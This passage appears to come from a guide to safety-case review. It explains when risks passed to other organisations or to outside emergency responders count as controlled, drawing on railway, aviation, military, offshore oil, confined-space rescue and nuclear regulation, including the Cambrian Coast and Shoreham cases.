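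The manual has separate provisions for transferring a risk to another organisation and for high-risk hazards in operations that are already running.

### US military practice

The US armed forces use a standard called MIL-STD-882, which covers hazards in weapons and other defence systems from design to disposal. The current edition, MIL-STD-882E Change 1, is the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The original 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), includes the term "event risk", which the air traffic manual lacks. It means the risk from a hazard during a particular event, for a specified configuration of hardware and software. Such events include tests, demonstrations and the delivery of equipment to troops.

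Military programmes also set a "target risk", the level that the programme manager plans to reach through mitigations, which is separate from the event risk of the system in its present state. If the invented taxiway were a military system and opened with the procedure and the markings but without the radar, its event risk would be 0.8 collisions per billion crossings. Its target risk, which assumes the planned radar is in place, would be 0.08. A commander would need the event risk to decide whether to open the taxiway, while an official deciding whether to buy the radar would need both figures.

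The order of the steps also differs. In the Department of Defense's eight-element safety process, verifying the reduction in risk comes immediately before accepting the risk. Air traffic managers accept a prediction first, then carry out the measures and verify the result. The military order makes it harder to accept a benefit that nobody has demonstrated, although in a long programme the steps are likely to repeat as the design changes.

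In another respect, the military approach is more permissive. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept "without additional mitigation". Programme managers can accept low and medium risks. An event with a high risk can still go ahead, but the top acquisition official of the service concerned must accept the risk and a representative of the users must formally agree. At the taxiway, a missing signature for the paint would keep the crossing closed under the air traffic rules, but under the military rules a sufficiently senior official who knew the risk was 4 per billion could open it.

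The standard's definition also implies that the risk without the radar is unacceptable if an official would accept it only because the radar is coming next year. The official should either accept the system as it stands or wait for the radar.

Funding gets less attention. The 2012 edition defines an acquisition programme as a "directed, funded effort", but a funded programme may not have money for every mitigation in it, so a safety case author still has to check that each one is funded.

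### British nuclear and defence practice

The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for more evidence as a plant nears operation, and it expects the safety case for each stage to give confidence that later stages can be safe. A case for building a plant can therefore describe an alarm that engineers will install later, but a case for running the plant has to address the alarm as it exists.

Operators can also split a stage so that they test equipment before the main danger is present. At some plants, they run the system on non-radioactive material before bringing in radioactive material. This helps when a rule requires proof that a measure works before the system runs, since it may be impossible to test the measure fully until then. At the taxiway, the airport could rehearse the new procedure with aircraft while the runway is closed to other traffic.

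The nuclear guidance has no rule as specific as the air traffic one on who can sign. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks inspectors to check that the operator has identified everything in the safety case that somebody has to carry out, including operating limits, maintenance and actions by staff. The operator must record these items in a form that lets people track each one "onto plant". Tracking items this way tests whether the measure is in place at the plant, which a signature cannot establish. But it works only if the operator has listed the measure, and the operator may never list a future improvement that the safety case describes vaguely.

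The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) sets different tests for military equipment at successive milestones. Before the ministry accepts a system, the safety case report should show that the system has reached the agreed level of safety or that "solutions have been identified". An identified solution may have no budget and no owner, so this test is easy to pass. Before the equipment enters service, the report must confirm that all prerequisites and management arrangements are in place, including facilities, training courses and logistic support. A project could pass the earlier milestone by citing a planned training course and fail the later one because nobody had paid for the instructors.

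The UK Ministry of Defence also recognises that a project may have to pass a milestone with some safety information missing. The responsible official can then attach "caveats", or limits on how people may use the equipment. The official should consider how to tell users about the limits, how to enforce them, whether they create new hazards and whether several limits might interact badly. The official should not rush this work because of project pressure to reach the milestone. A caveat at the taxiway might allow crossings only in daylight and clear weather. The official should also plan how to remove the caveat through reviews and the normal approval process, so the arrival of the radar would not by itself allow crossings at night.

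## When does a risk passed to another organisation count as controlled?

Whoever writes a limit on use usually relies on someone else to follow it. Under European railway law, a hazard passed on in this way counts as controlled only when the recipient has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution, so a warning alone is not enough. Agreement doesn't prove that the solution works, so the railway needs more evidence before it can accept the change.

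### The European railway rule

Regulation 402/2013 has applied since May 2015 to technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway. Under Article 5(2), the company proposing a change (the "proposer") remains responsible for risks from its suppliers and subcontractors, even if their contracts bring them into the risk management process.

Annex I has rules for interfaces, the points where several organisations must work together to manage a risk:

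- The organisations manage the shared hazards jointly, and the proposer coordinates them.
- An organisation that needs a safety measure it cannot carry out itself transfers the hazard to one that can, once the second organisation has agreed.
- Anyone who finds that a measure is inadequate tells the proposer, which tells the organisation responsible for the measure. That organisation then warns everyone affected, including users of other systems that it knows rely on the same measure.
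- If the organisations cannot agree, the proposer has to find a solution.

The European Commission allows a proposer to give other organisations only tasks within "the scope of their responsibility and domain of control". A railway could not, for example, make a train operator responsible for repairing the track.

Under point 4.2 of the annex, a transferred hazard stays open in the sender's record until the other organisation has evaluated the risk and "the solution is agreed by all concerned". A 2015 amendment changed several definitions and the rules on technical failures, but did not change this requirement.

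"Controlled" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech, because point 4.2 does not require the agreed measure to exist yet. A different part of the annex requires that, before the proposer accepts the change, each organisation demonstrate that it has fulfilled its own safety requirements and an independent assessment body review the demonstration. A hazard can therefore count as controlled months before anyone may rely on the measure.

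### A speed rule at a level crossing

Suppose a railway is replacing the equipment that switches on the warning lights at a level crossing. (The example and its figures are invented.) A sensor 450 metres from the crossing detects each train, and road users need 27 seconds' warning. The supplier calculates that trains must approach at no more than 60 km/h. A train at 90 km/h would arrive after 18 seconds.

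The supplier can't make trains slow down, because a separate company, the train operator, employs the drivers and writes their instructions. The supplier therefore records the hazard and asks the railway, as proposer, to arrange its transfer.

The operator then evaluates the risk, using knowledge that the supplier lacks. Its heaviest trains need a long distance to brake, and at night its drivers cannot see the crossing in time. It concludes that a speed rule will work only if the railway also installs a sign well before the sensor. If the supplier had just printed "maximum 60 km/h" in its manual, perhaps nobody would have noticed that a sign was needed.

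| What has happened so far | Does the hazard count as controlled? | Can the railway accept the change? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has put the speed limit in its manual | No | No |
| The operator has confirmed that it received the manual | No | No |
| The operator has evaluated the risk, but the railway refuses to install the sign | No, because they have not agreed on the solution | No |
| The supplier, the operator and the railway have agreed on the rule and the sign | Yes | No, because nobody has demonstrated either measure |
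| The sign is up, the drivers have been trained, speed records show that they comply, and the assessor has reviewed the evidence | Yes | Yes, if the rest of the safety case holds |

The agreement covers only the companies that made it. If a freight company starts using the line next year, its drivers may not know the rule, and the railway has to evaluate the hazard again with that company.

The railway should also ask whether it needs to pass the hazard on at all. If it moved the sensor back to 675 metres, a train at 90 km/h would give the full 27 seconds' warning, and no driver would have to remember a special limit.

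### Safety-related application conditions

Signalling suppliers have a standard way of passing on conditions like the 60 km/h limit. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, calls them safety-related application conditions, meaning rules and constraints that users must observe for the equipment's safety case to hold. A supplier exports a condition by listing it in its own safety case. The next safety case up must either show that the condition is met or pass it on to the next user.

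RAIB's *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes the three levels of safety case in the standard. At each level, the speed condition becomes more specific:

1. A **generic product** safety case covers equipment that many railways could use. The condition is that a train's speed must not exceed the sensor's distance divided by the warning time.
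2. A **generic application** safety case covers one type of installation, such as crossings that need 27 seconds' warning. The speed must not exceed the distance divided by 27 seconds.
3. A **specific application** safety case covers one site. With the sensor at 450 metres, the limit is 60 km/h.

At the third level there are no more engineers to pass the condition to, so it has to become an instruction to drivers.

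A new edition of the standard, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), came out in May 2026, and the British version of the 2018 edition remains available until May 2029. The new edition has a clause on dependencies between safety cases. It focuses on the evidence a safety case must present and mostly doesn't specify who does the work. A supplier could therefore list its speed limit as the standard requires while the hazard remained uncontrolled under European law, because no train operator had evaluated it.

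The 2015 amendment to the regulation connects the two systems by requiring a proposer that relies on the regulation's numerical targets for technical failures to enter the equipment's application conditions in the hazard record. The conditions then pass to whichever organisation has to demonstrate that the equipment works safely as part of the railway. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, goes further and wants every chapter of a project's safety case to detail its constraints, dependencies, assumptions and caveats. This makes conditions harder to hide, though the next reader can more easily overlook one in a long list.

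### Risk transfer in US air traffic

In its air traffic manual, the FAA calls passing a risk to another party "risk transfer". The recipient must accept the risk, and the parties then document the transfer, for example in a letter of agreement. The aim is to give the risk to whoever can manage it best. A controller can give the job of keeping two aircraft apart to a pilot who has the other one in sight, and the FAA can hire a specialist company to maintain equipment.

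Transfer cannot be the only treatment for a high risk. At the hypothetical taxiway in the previous section, the existing controls left 40 collisions per billion crossings. If the airport operator signed a letter accepting that risk, the rate would still be 40, and the taxiway would have to stay closed. The parties must also monitor a transferred risk until the appropriate organisation has verified the prediction.

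The European rule contains no such ban, but its requirement to demonstrate that the safety requirements are met has a similar effect. The US rule is easier to apply early because a reviewer can reject a bare transfer without waiting for evidence.

Some organisations cannot accept a risk even if they want to. A company that runs a control tower under contract may propose a change, but an FAA manager has to accept the safety risk on its behalf. Even when headquarters has accepted the risk of a national change, a facility that cannot comply with all the safety requirements must carry out its own assessment and obtain local acceptance before the change goes ahead there. This rule covers cases where someone has agreed to a measure that the people on site cannot carry out.

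When organisations disagree, European law leaves the solution to the proposer, which has an interest in the answer because it wants the change. For risks that cross the agency's internal divisions, FAA (2024) guidance sends disagreements to a committee and then, if necessary, to an executive council. This works because all the divisions belong to one agency, whereas a railway and an independent train operator have no shared management to appeal to.

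### Drones, cars and medical devices

The organisation expected to meet a condition is often not involved in setting it. A drone operator may depend on a mobile phone network to control its aircraft, but the phone company may not know that the flight is taking place.

European aviation authorities use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules. One of its safety objectives is that external services are adequate for the flight. Version 2.0, from 2019, asks for more assurance as the risk of the operation rises:

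- **Low:** the drone operator declares that the service will perform well enough, and need not have evidence available.
- **Medium:** the operator has evidence that the service can perform as required for the whole flight, such as a service-level agreement with the provider. It must also be able to monitor the service and react if it deteriorates.
- **High:** a demonstration supports the evidence, and a competent third party validates the claim.

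At the low level, the drone operator can take credit for the phone network without asking the phone company anything, which the European railway rule would not allow. At the medium level, a signed agreement isn't enough, because the operator must also be able to notice when the connection fails and respond. This addition is sensible because compensation from the phone company would not help land the drone.

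Car makers have a different problem because a supplier may finish its safety work before it has a customer. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls a part developed this way a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle. A chip maker might assume that the car will cut power to the motor within 50 milliseconds of a fault signal.

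When the supplier writes that assumption, nobody can accept it because the car has not been designed yet. The car maker has to check it later against the real vehicle. If the real delay is 80 milliseconds instead of the assumed 50, the car maker can change the vehicle, ask the supplier to change the chip, or show that the extra delay does no harm. Until the assumption has been checked, the chip's safety case supports only a conditional claim about the car.

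The risk from a medical device may pass to a nurse or a patient who never agreed to take it on. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires manufacturers first to reduce risks through safe design and manufacture, then to add protective measures such as alarms, and only then to rely on safety information and training. A manufacturer that could put a guard on a needle cannot just print a warning instead.

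The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the standard for medical-device risk management, had an annex that told manufacturers not to claim any additional risk reduction from information given to users. The reasoning was that the law at the time required manufacturers to tell users about residual risks, and telling users about those risks doesn't reduce them.

This was too strict for some instructions. "Disconnect the pump before a scan" can prevent an injury, whereas "this implant may cause an allergic reaction" mainly helps a patient decide whether to have it. The 2017 regulation counts safety information as a way to control risk, and the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 allows credit for it but requires manufacturers to verify that their risk controls are effective. A manufacturer can test an instruction by watching nurses use the pump. If two in ten forget to disconnect it, the instruction deserves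 much less than full credit.

### Accepting a duty without the means to perform it

An organisation or a person can sincerely accept a duty and still be unable to perform it reliably. On 24 July 2013, a passenger train derailed at Angrois in north-western Spain, killing 80 people and injuring 144. Bustos (2026) reports in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial* that the train entered a curve with an 80 km/h limit at 200 km/h while the driver was on a work-related phone call.

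The train had equipment for the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which brakes automatically when a train goes too fast. But it had been off since June 2012 because its faults were causing stops and delays. The train operator, Renfe, had gone back to an older system with the approval of Adif, which manages the track. A witness told a Spanish parliamentary inquiry that the older system checked speed only near its signals. Between signals, keeping to the speed limit was up to the driver.

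The driver had that duty and a brake, but he had no protection against a lapse in his own attention. Only other people could provide that. Metropolitano reports that Renfe's former head of traffic safety testified that the company had proposed track beacons in 2008 where the speed limit drops sharply. He said that only the infrastructure manager could install them and that Spain's rail accident investigators had found them unnecessary. He was defending his own company's record, but the European rule on "domain of control" is meant to respect the division of powers he described.

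In January 2026 a court upheld the driver's sentence of two and a half years and acquitted Adif's former head of traffic safety. It found that he had followed the established standards for commissioning new lines, according to Ara's *The former head of traffic safety at Adif has been acquitted*. Bustos reports that the majority considered the risk acceptable under the rules of the time and thought the driver was responsible for managing it. The majority also found no proof, to the near-certainty required in criminal law, that a further risk study would have prevented the crash. One judge dissented, arguing that European standards required a risk evaluation before the line opened and that skipping it had left the whole burden on the driver.

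A safety case reviewer has to ask what happens when the driver makes a mistake, and saying that the driver is responsible does not answer that question. The reviewer does not have to decide whether anyone committed a crime.

A failure on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales is an even clearer example, because the staff had agreed to make a check that their equipment did not allow. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the temporary speed restrictions that the signalling system should have sent them. There was no accident, but RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) records that one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people at the crossing enough warning.

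The computer that sends speed limits to trains had restarted the night before. The restart erased its temporary speed restrictions, so a second computer had to load them again. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed the second computer to a lower safety level than the job required and relied on a human check to compensate. After each restart, signallers had to compare the restrictions on a screen with a printed list before letting trains run.

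That night, part of the second computer's software failed, probably because its database was corrupt. That part both loaded the restrictions and updated the signallers' screen, so the restrictions never loaded and the screen kept showing the old ones as active, with green flags. The button that allowed trains to run again should have been disabled, but it still worked.

The signallers could have followed their instructions perfectly and still found nothing wrong. The check could work only if the screen had a separate source of information, and RAIB found that neither of the system's main specifications required one. Ansaldo STS had decided against fitting a more durable type of memory because it believed the signallers' check was sufficient. The system restarted 10 to 12 times a year, and the railway relied on this check each time.

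After the incident, the control centre changed the procedure. Staff now trigger a second reset after a restart and use a separate data logger to check that the restrictions have loaded. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving them. These people have roughly the same duty as the signallers had, but they can see whether the restrictions are there.

### When nobody checks the whole chain

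Several organisations missed the flaw in the Cambrian system, and each had some reason to think that another had dealt with it. The second computer came from a design for a high-speed line in France. Ansaldo STS wrote a safety report stating that the French product met its safety requirements, and Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway infrastructure, countersigned it. The report did not mention that the French design was unfinished.

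The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It raised a comment in its most serious category because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo STS replied that there was no product safety case because its French customer had not asked for one, and sent the customer's review of the wider system instead. The assessor accepted this and closed the comment.

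The French line's designers then moved the temporary restrictions to memory that survives a restart, which removed the need for a manual check each time. The check would have been awkward there because track maintenance staff set the restrictions from a different building. The Welsh line kept the old memory and the check, supported by an assessment of the French design from before this change.

Current European law might have made this harder to miss. It bars an assessment body from reopening another body's report on a system that has already been accepted, which saves a lot of duplicated work. But the rule applies only if the system will operate under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, and the people who set the restrictions on the French line were different from those who set them on the Welsh line.

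Small error rates add up as conditions pass from one organisation to the next. As an invented example, suppose a supplier exports 200 conditions through four organisations, and each hand-over preserves a condition correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 92% of the conditions arrive intact and 15 or 16 do not, even though each organisation could truthfully report that it handled 98% of them correctly. Real errors may well cluster, for instance when a translator or a new contractor misunderstands a whole group of conditions.

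Somebody therefore has to check the whole, and Regulation 402/2013 gives this job to the proposer, which must make sure that risk management covers both the system and its place in the railway. Network Rail had a comparable role under the earlier European standards, and it reviewed the supplier's documents without spotting the gaps. RAIB concluded that Network Rail probably lacked the experience and support to examine the detailed requirements rigorously. Network Rail had hired specialists and set up expert review groups, but nobody had asked those groups or the assessor to examine the second computer's specifications critically.

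RAIB recommended that Network Rail adopt a mandatory procedure for its role as a client, covering what it expects from each supplier and how it traces safety evidence through a project. Stewart (2023), in the Office of Rail and Road letter *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, reports that the recommendation is closed, with no further action planned.

A reviewer with little time can test a chain by starting at its far end. At the invented crossing, the reviewer would ask a few drivers what speed limit applies before the sensor, then check how fast their trains passed it.

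## Can a safety case count on emergency services and outside responders?

A fire brigade or spill contractor does its work only after something has gone wrong, so it is harder for a reviewer to check than the speed of trains approaching a crossing, which the reviewer can check on any working day. The responder may also never have heard of the site that relies on it, unlike a train operator that has agreed to manage a hazard under European railway law.

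A safety case can still count on outside responders if they have agreed to a specific task, have practised it and can do it in time, and if the accident would not stop them. US rules differ in how much of this the operator must prove.

### Oil-spill contracts

When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, clean-up equipment arrived hours late. Congress responded with a law that makes owners of oil-carrying ships arrange private responders before a spill. They must do this "by contract or other approved means", a phrase for which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 155.1020 Definitions* lists five possibilities:

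1. The shipowner has a written contract with an oil spill removal organisation. The contract must ensure that named people and equipment are available in a given area within a given time.
2. The owner certifies that it owns, operates or directly controls the people and equipment itself.
3. The owner is an active member of a local or regional organisation that has identified people and equipment able to respond in time.
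4. The parties sign a document acknowledging that the organisation "intends to commit the resources". The document must list the resources and let the Coast Guard verify them through tests, inspections and exercises.
5. The organisation consents in writing to the owner naming it and its available resources in the plan. This is enough only in limited cases, such as ships that carry oil as a secondary cargo.

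The fourth option is a weaker promise than a contract, but the Coast Guard can check whether the boats and skimmers exist. The fifth option is weaker still. A related section of the Code of Federal Regulations lets ships other than tankers use it for medium-sized spills if they hold less than 250 barrels of oil.

Oil terminals on land have similar options. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Methods of ensuring the availability of response resources* requires the terminals to keep the contracts on site and show them to the Coast Guard on request.

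The Coast Guard at first required shipowners only to identify salvage and firefighting resources that could reach the nearest port within 24 hours. It expected the benefits of a fast response to persuade the industry to build the capacity. It later wrote detailed requirements, and owners must now secure salvors and firefighters too, by contract or other approved means.

Even a contract doesn't guarantee that responders will arrive on time. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of this subpart*, the quantities and arrival times for salvage and firefighting are "planning criteria, not performance standards", and they rest on assumptions that may not hold in a real incident. A shipowner can therefore comply with the rule and still wait too long for a tug. A safety case that claims the tug will arrive within 12 hours needs further evidence, such as records of past call-outs.

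A contractor can also sign with many shipowners, because the definition does not require it to reserve equipment for any one of them. Sharing equipment keeps the price down and works well unless two large spills happen in the same week.

### Containing a blown-out well

Responders can be under contract and well equipped but unprepared for the task an accident requires. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig off Louisiana killed 11 people, and oil flowed from the well beneath it for 87 days. BP, which operated the well, had contractors to collect oil from the surface, but neither BP nor the rest of the industry had equipment ready to seal or capture the flow from a damaged well about 1,500 metres down.

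Engineers had to design and adapt that equipment during the spill. In May they lowered a steel dome over the largest leak, but ice-like crystals of gas and water clogged it. A capping stack, a heavy set of valves that fits on top of a well, stopped the flow on 15 July.

Later that year, the US offshore regulator began asking companies to show they had access to containment equipment before they drilled in deep water. The well-control rule in the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016) wrote access to such equipment into the permanent regulations. Companies don't have to own the equipment, and many share capping stacks through a consortium.

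The required proof is mostly physical. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the source control, containment, and collocated equipment requirements?* requires equipment used only for containment to be available for inspection at all times. This equipment includes hydraulic power, debris-removal tools and, after the experience with the dome, hydrate control.

An inspector can confirm that a capping stack is in a warehouse and that its valves close. Showing that a crew could fit it to a damaged well in deep water is harder, so a safety case should claim less confidence in the whole operation than in the valves.

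### Rescue from confined spaces

A worker who collapses in a tank full of toxic gas may have only minutes to live. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to arrange for rescue when they send people into tanks, sewers and similar spaces that are hard to leave and may contain a serious hazard. Employers may use an outside service, such as the local fire department.

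The steelworkers' union legally challenged the first version of the rules, from 1993, calling the provision on outside rescuers vague and ineffective. OSHA's *Permit-Required Confined Spaces* (1998) records comments that some employers had named their local fire service without finding out whether it could perform this kind of rescue. The revised rules require employers to evaluate the speed and skill of rescue services, choose one that is good enough, tell it about the hazards and give it access to the spaces so that it can plan and practise. OSHA wants employers to verify that a public service is "trained, equipped, able, and willing".

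During the revision, OSHA proposed that employers "ensure" that the rescuers would perform adequately. Some employers objected that nobody could judge this until a rescue had succeeded or failed. OSHA agreed and based the duty on the employer's evaluation of the rescuers instead. A safety case likewise has to rest on what people can find out before an emergency.

According to OSHA's *Appendix F to § 1910.146*, a guide to evaluating and choosing confined-space rescue services, an employer does not comply by posting the fire department's number or planning to dial 911. Rescuers need to stand by at the entrance if the air could kill quickly, but a response time of 10 or 15 minutes might be adequate if the worst likely injury is a broken bone. They must practise at least once a year unless they have carried out a real confined-space rescue in that time. An employer may not rely on a service that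 declines, "for whatever reason".

Public services can still qualify. In its fact sheet *Is 911 Your Confined Space Rescue Plan?*, OSHA calls them a suitable choice if advance planning shows that they are capable, available and prepared.

But even a capable and willing fire department may be at another fire. In a letter to a Kentucky firm, OSHA (2008) considered a department that had passed its evaluation and a practice rescue but could not guarantee that it would be available during the work. OSHA said the employer could use the department only if it kept in close contact with it throughout. If the department became unavailable, the employer had to get the workers out at once, and nobody could go back in until the supervisor had confirmed that rescuers were available again.

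For construction sites, OSHA's *§ 1926.1211 Rescue and emergency services* (2015) requires employers to choose a rescue service that agrees to tell them immediately if it becomes unavailable. Even a busy fire department can keep that modest promise. The arrangement works because the employer can stop the job within minutes, but not every hazardous activity can be stopped that quickly.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

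Chemical plants often use a numerical method called layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide which safeguards count. It has been in general use since the publication of a textbook in 2001 (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026, *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*). Analysts take one accident scenario at a time and check whether it has enough independent layers of protection to meet the company's risk limit (Dowell, 2010, *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?*).

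The consultancy Primatech says a safeguard must meet at least three conditions to be credited. It must be effective, meaning it can prevent or limit the particular accident being analysed. It must be independent of whatever started the accident and of the other layers of protection. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check it works as often as the analysis claims.

Suppose a tank of flammable liquid has a level controller that fails once in ten years and lets the tank overflow. (The example is invented, and it assumes that every overflow that gets past the layers causes a fire that kills a worker.) The company's limit is one such fire in 100,000 years. The tank has an alarm that prompts an operator to close a valve, which fails one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off, which fails one time in a hundred. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the overflow by each chance of failure:

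| Layers counted | Calculation (per year) | Expected fatal fires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | One in 10 years |
| Shut-off | 0.1 × 0.01 | One in 1,000 years |
| Shut-off and alarm | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | One in 10,000 years |
| Shut-off, alarm and county fire brigade | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | One in 100,000 years |

The last row meets the limit only because the analyst assumed that the brigade fails one time in ten. Analysts who follow the textbook usually give public emergency response no credit, because the brigade responds after the liquid has escaped and its performance depends on traffic, other calls and much else that the plant neither controls nor audits. The brigade would also fail the effectiveness test in this scenario, because a worker beside the tank could be dead before the first engine left the station. The company needs another layer at the plant, such as a second shut-off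 with its own sensor and valve.

The plant's own safeguards can fail the tests too. If the alarm used the same sensor as the level controller, a broken sensor could cause the overflow and also stop the alarm from sounding. The safety case could then give the alarm no credit against that failure, and the expected rate would go back to one fire in 1,000 years.

Primatech notes that a safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another. For example, a fire brigade might stop a slow fire from reaching nearby houses even if it cannot save a worker beside the tank. Giving the brigade no credit in any scenario is therefore a cautious simplification. It prevents analysts from using an untested estimate of the brigade's effectiveness to make up for gaps in the plant's own safeguards.

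### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether a nuclear plant could count on governments that had refused to help. The Long Island Lighting Company had built the plant, Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, Congress and the NRC had made off-site emergency planning a condition of an operating licence. Such plans generally had to cover a zone of about 10 miles around the plant, and state or local governments normally helped to write and carry them out, according to an NRC appeal ruling.

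After working with the company for years, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no plan could protect its residents, and it resolved not to adopt or carry out any plan for Shoreham. New York State also refused to take part. The company then wrote its own plan, which gave its employees jobs that police and county staff would normally do, such as directing traffic.

An NRC licensing board rejected the plan in 1985. The board had found that an uncontrolled evacuation would take longer than a controlled one. Nothing in the record suggested that either government would ever join the planning, and the board would not speculate about what either might do once the plant was running.

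The company still had to test its plan. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a White House memo (Roberts, 1986), describes an exercise planned for 13 February in which NRC officials would "stand in" for state and local ones. The county made it a crime to take part in a test that simulated its officials' roles without its approval. A federal court struck down the law three days before the exercise (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986).

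The exercise went ahead without either government. The Federal Emergency Management Agency normally judges such plans as a whole. This time it gave no overall finding because of a dispute over the company's legal power to carry out the plan, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors.

### The NRC's presumption

The NRC's commissioners disagreed with the licensing board. In a 1986 ruling, they reasoned that state and county officials would do their best to protect people in a real accident, and would use the company's plan because it was better than having none. This became known as the "realism doctrine". In 1987 the commissioners added a version of it to the regulations, despite receiving about 11,500 individual letters. Most of the public attention was on Shoreham and on Seabrook, a New Hampshire plant with a similar dispute.

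The NRC (1988) text of the rule lets a company rely on its own plan if it meets three conditions. Its failure to meet the normal standards must result wholly or substantially from the governments' refusal. It must have made a sustained, good-faith effort to get them to take part, and its plan must give reasonable assurance that people can and will be protected. In judging the plan, the NRC makes two presumptions:

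- State and local officials will use their best efforts in an emergency. The NRC treats this as a fact and tells its licensing boards to reject claims to the contrary.
- The officials will generally follow the company's plan. Opponents can rebut this, for instance by offering an adequate plan of their own that they would really use.

The best argument for the presumptions is that refusing to plan for an emergency is poor evidence that officials would refuse to act in one. County leaders who want to keep a plant closed have a reason to say they would never cooperate, but that reason disappears once radioactive material is drifting towards their residents. The NRC pointed out that American officials had always tried to protect the public in emergencies. It also noted that the governments preferred a planned response to an improvised one, so they would plausibly use the only plan available.

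The NRC's second reason was that Congress had not wanted to penalise a company because a state or county failed to produce a plan. Without the rule, a local government might have been able to close a finished plant by refusing to write one. This reason concerns who should decide whether a plant runs, and it doesn't show that residents would get out in time.

The best argument against the presumptions is that willing officials may still be unable to carry out the plan. Police who have never seen it would have to learn their posts while the roads filled with traffic. In a letter opposing the rule, Illinois's governor, Thompson (1987), called government participation essential and stressed the need to exercise the plans. Under the rule, a government that has refused to take part in planning does not have to join an exercise, so the people the plan depends on most may never have been tested.

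Some individuals might also refuse. Education Week's *N.R.C. Acts on Nuclear Plant Evacuations* (1987) reports that teachers near Seabrook said they would not take part in an evacuation. A presumption about how state and local officials will act is weak evidence of what a particular teacher will do.

Under the NRC's change, a company's emergency plan still had to provide adequate protection, and the NRC could still refuse a licence. Suffolk County (1987) therefore overstated the change when it told its residents that the NRC wanted to eliminate the requirement for effective emergency preparedness. But the NRC accepted that a company's plan was unlikely to protect people as well as one with full government participation. It made "due allowance" for standards that the company could not meet alone, which may be fair to the company but does not shorten an evacuation.

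Massachusetts, New York and others challenged the rule in court, but a federal appeals court upheld it in September 1988 (NRC, 1988). The court thought it reasonable to predict that governments would follow the only existing plan in an emergency. It also said that opponents could rebut this presumption without offering their own plan, and could challenge its use at a particular plant.

One of the challengers, the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the rule contained an unstated third presumption, that the governments would have the resources to follow the plan. The court disagreed and left the question of resources open. That question matters most for a safety case. The NRC had good grounds to presume that the governments would be willing, but that presumption is not evidence that they would have buses, radios or trained drivers.

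OSHA's guidance would have led to a different answer, because it bars an employer from relying on a rescuer who declines. The difference may be partly practical, since an employer can find another rescue team or postpone the work, whereas Shoreham's owner could not replace the county. That makes the NRC's difficulty easier to understand, but a resident five miles from the plant needs at least as much proof that responders will come as a worker in a tank does.

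No accident at Shoreham ever tested the presumption. In 1989 the company agreed to close the plant and transfer it to a state authority for one dollar, in a settlement that let the company raise electricity prices. The NRC issued a full-power licence that April, but the plant never operated commercially. Seabrook received its licence in 1990 despite opposition from Massachusetts, and went into service.

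If a government is unwilling to help, a reactor's owner can also try to depend on it less. The NRC's July proposals (NRC, 2026) would let all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, with planning zones that fit each plant's design. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commission aims to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. An owner with a smaller zone might depend on fewer outside bodies, but would need evidence that the reactor cannot release enough radioactive material to endanger people beyond that zone.

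### Deciding whether a responder counts

Suppose the chemical company with the overflowing tank wants credit for the county fire brigade in a different scenario, a slow fire that would take two hours to reach nearby houses. The brigade could help here, so the claim is worth testing.

The company first needs the brigade's **agreement** to this task. In a letter, the fire chief should state which engines and how much firefighting foam the brigade will send, and how soon, and promise to tell the plant when the brigade is unavailable. Without the letter, the company has no agreed amount of foam or arrival time to put in its safety case, even though the fire chief may well send every engine without having signed anything. Similarly, a government may respond to the misuse of an AI system without having promised its developer to do so.

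**Capability** depends on the specific fire. If the fire needs 20,000 litres of foam concentrate and the county owns 5,000, the brigade cannot put it out, however quickly it arrives. The company could buy the missing 15,000 litres and store them on site, which would make that part of the mitigation the company's own instead of a third party's.

**Exercises** test whether the brigade can do what the letter describes, but a few successful drills prove less than people tend to think. A brigade that fails one time in three would still have about a 9% chance of succeeding in six drills out of six. Six successes are therefore decent evidence that the brigade succeeds more often than not, but weak evidence that it fails only one time in ten. The evidence is weaker still if everyone has known about the drills for a month.

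The last condition is **independence**, which means that neither the accident nor its cause should keep responders from helping. If smoke from a fire covers the only road to the plant, the fire brigade can't get there. A storm could start the fire and flood half the county at the same time. Rough seas can wreck a tanker and also slow the cleanup boats, which US oil-spill rules partly account for by defining the worst case as the loss of a ship's entire cargo in adverse weather.

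A severe failure of this kind happened in Japan in March 2011. The emergency centre for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was about five kilometres away. The earthquake that led to the accident cut the centre's power and communications, and rising radiation later forced its staff to leave.

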